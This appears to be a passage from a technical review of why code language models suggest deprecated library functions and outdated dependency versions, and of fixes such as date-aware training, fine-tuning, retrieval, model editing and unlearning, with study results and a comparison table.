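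### Deprecated functions in code

Software libraries change quickly, and their developers mark old functions as deprecated before removing them. PyTorch replaced the function torch.gels with torch.lstsq in 2019, and replaced torch.lstsq with torch.linalg.lstsq in 2021. Public code written before each change still contains the old names.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 cases in which one of eight Python libraries had replaced an old call with a new one, along with 28,125 real functions that used either the old or the new call. They cut each function off just before the line containing that call and asked seven models to continue. According to Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, the 2024 study found that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated.

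That rate depends heavily on the surrounding code. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, used the same collection to test four open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The models produced the deprecated function in 23% to 63% of cases when the preceding lines came mostly from outdated code, and in 5% to 11% when they came from up-to-date code. However, Tran and colleagues had moved some of the hardest up-to-date cases into the outdated group. The surrounding code partly indicates its own date, so a developer who maintains old code will see more deprecated suggestions than one who starts afresh.

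The most relevant evidence on the models of 2026 concerns library versions rather than individual functions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to state a version for each library. Depending on the model, the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff. The models also tended to choose the same versions. Three-quarters of the versions they gave for the `requests` library, which has more than 50 releases, were 2.31.0.

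The researchers got the cutoffs behind both ends of the 9-to-31-month range by asking the models, which is unreliable. For GPT-5.4, whose developer publishes a cutoff, the lag was about 16 months. An older version may also be an appropriate answer to some questions, since three-quarters of them dated from 2020 to 2022.

But many of the choices caused problems. Between 37% and 56% of the tasks included a version with a known security flaw, and 72% to 91% of those flaws, depending on the model, had become public before the model's cutoff. Some versions would not install because they needed a component that Python had dropped in 2023. Wang and colleagues attribute the lag to the larger amount of documentation and code that mentions older releases.

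A developer can also specify which library version to use, but the model may still write code that doesn't work with that version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved only 48% to 51% of the problems in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of writing code for specified library versions.

### Is frequency the cause?

None of these studies changed how often a model saw the old and new answers, so they only suggest that frequency is the cause. Hossain and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and compare models that differ in many other ways. Vladika and colleagues only count mentions. The study of library versions infers the effect of frequency from the age of the versions the models chose.

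The replay and deduplication experiments changed the text that language models were trained on, and the balance of old and new text clearly affected which text the models predicted best. But the experiments measured the probability of whole documents, not which of two answers a model is more likely to give. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different proportions of old and new statements about the same facts, then ask them about those facts without specifying a date.

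### Adding a date to training or fine-tuning

If a model has learned both the old and the new answer, the fix is to tell it which period to use. Dhingra and colleagues trained a model with a year placed before each text. Adding the year improved the model's recall of facts from its training period and made its confidence about later facts better calibrated. The method requires reliable dates, which web crawls often lack.

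In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text extended to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Fine-tuning can set the period a model's answers reflect by default, without adding dates to the questions.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 2022 answers to 5,000 of these questions. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose questions for which at least some of the model's ten sampled answers were already close to the right one. On undated questions from other Wikipedia pages, the fine-tuned model's score for 2022 answers was up to 62% higher than the original model's. Fine-tuning worked better than stating the year and giving a few examples.

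This is good evidence for the third cause, because the model cannot have learned the answers to the test questions from the fine-tuning examples. Part of the gain could come from learning the expected form of the answers. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned towards 2010 instead, the score for 2010 answers rose to 2.8 times the original model's score, which shows that fine-tuning can move a model's default year.

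Setting the same year for every question can lead a model to guess when it does not know that year's answer. A second version of the method therefore chose, for each question, the latest year whose answer the model seemed to know. This version was the best of the methods at giving an answer that had been correct at some point, which is a sensible fallback when the model does not know the newest one.

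### Supplying newer text

Retrieval, which includes web search, gives the model newer text when it answers. It can help with all three causes if the model follows that text. Elbadry and colleagues found that retrieving only when their probe flagged an expired fact was more efficient and gave comparable accuracy. Vladika and colleagues improved medical answers by adding just the first result from PubMed, a database of medical research.

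Ashik and colleagues tested how well 11 older models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek-R1, follow instructions about changes that came after their training. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries and asked the models for an example of each updated function. Given only a short description of the change, the models adopted it in about 75% of cases, and about 43% of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Prompting the models to reason step by step or check their own code added about 11 percentage points.

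When a model failed to adopt a change, it left out the required function altogether in 42% of cases and used the old function in only 16%, so reliance on the old function was not the main obstacle. Many of the programs that failed to run passed the wrong parameters to the right function. Current models are better at programming and may make fewer such errors, but they would still depend on the search finding the right page.

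Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* that retrieval improved code for specified library versions, but that models often followed the retrieved examples too closely and missed small differences in the task. In tests by Wang and colleagues, supplying approved library version numbers from an outside source greatly reduced security flaws, while telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference.

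### Editing and unlearning old functions

The simplest fix for deprecated functions leaves the model unchanged. In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a program that scans the output for names on a list of deprecated functions, inserts the replacement, and has the model rewrite everything after it. This fixed more than 85% of deprecated calls in the open models. But the user has to wait for the scan, and someone has to maintain the list.

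Editing instead changes a model's weights so that it is more likely to use the new function. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten editing methods on three small code models. The most effective, AdaLoRA, also altered unrelated output. An improved version, AdaLoRA-L, changes only the layers that matter for a particular function, and it preserved unrelated output 46% to 79% better.

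Liu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later tested AdaLoRA-L and eight unlearning methods on a larger set of cases. Unlearning makes the model less likely to use the deprecated function but doesn't prescribe a replacement, because a programmer can often finish a line in several valid ways. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The last column shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a standard programming test.

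| Method | Deprecated function | Its replacement | Unrelated calls unchanged | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | 19.6% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| Random-label fine-tuning | 0.03% | 0.07% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8% | 88.0% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

The first figure in the table is the error rate only on prompts for which the model had produced the deprecated function at least once in five attempts, because Liu and colleagues excluded the rest.

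Models edited with AdaLoRA-L nearly always supplied the new function, but their scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming, fell by 90% on average across three models. The gains Lin and colleagues reported therefore did not carry over to editing thousands of cases.

Gradient difference was the best compromise. It raises the loss on completions with the deprecated function and lowers the loss on the model's own acceptable completions. It hardly changed HumanEval scores in any of the three models, but it was less precise in two of them than in the third, with 76% and 85% of unrelated calls staying the same.

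The method also worked less well for functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff. In StarCoder2, 16% of completions still used such functions after unlearning, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier. In DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12% and 1.7%. These estimates are rough because only three and seven functions, respectively, were deprecated after the cutoff. But a difference in this direction makes sense, since a model trained on the replacement function can produce that instead.

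A model trained to avoid a deprecated function may still not use the correct replacement. When Tran and colleagues applied an unlearning method called PROD to StarCoder2, deprecated calls fell from 57.4% to 11.7% on the cases used for unlearning, but correct replacements rose only from 7.2% to 18.6%. The remaining completions used neither. They then added a term to the loss that rewards the replacement over the deprecated function in the same context, which lowered deprecated calls to 4.2% and raised correct replacements to 51.6%. Across their four models, the combined method lowered HumanEval scores by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

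Any repair to the weights can itself become outdated. A model edited in 2020 to prefer torch.lstsq would have needed another edit in 2021, when PyTorch deprecated that function too.
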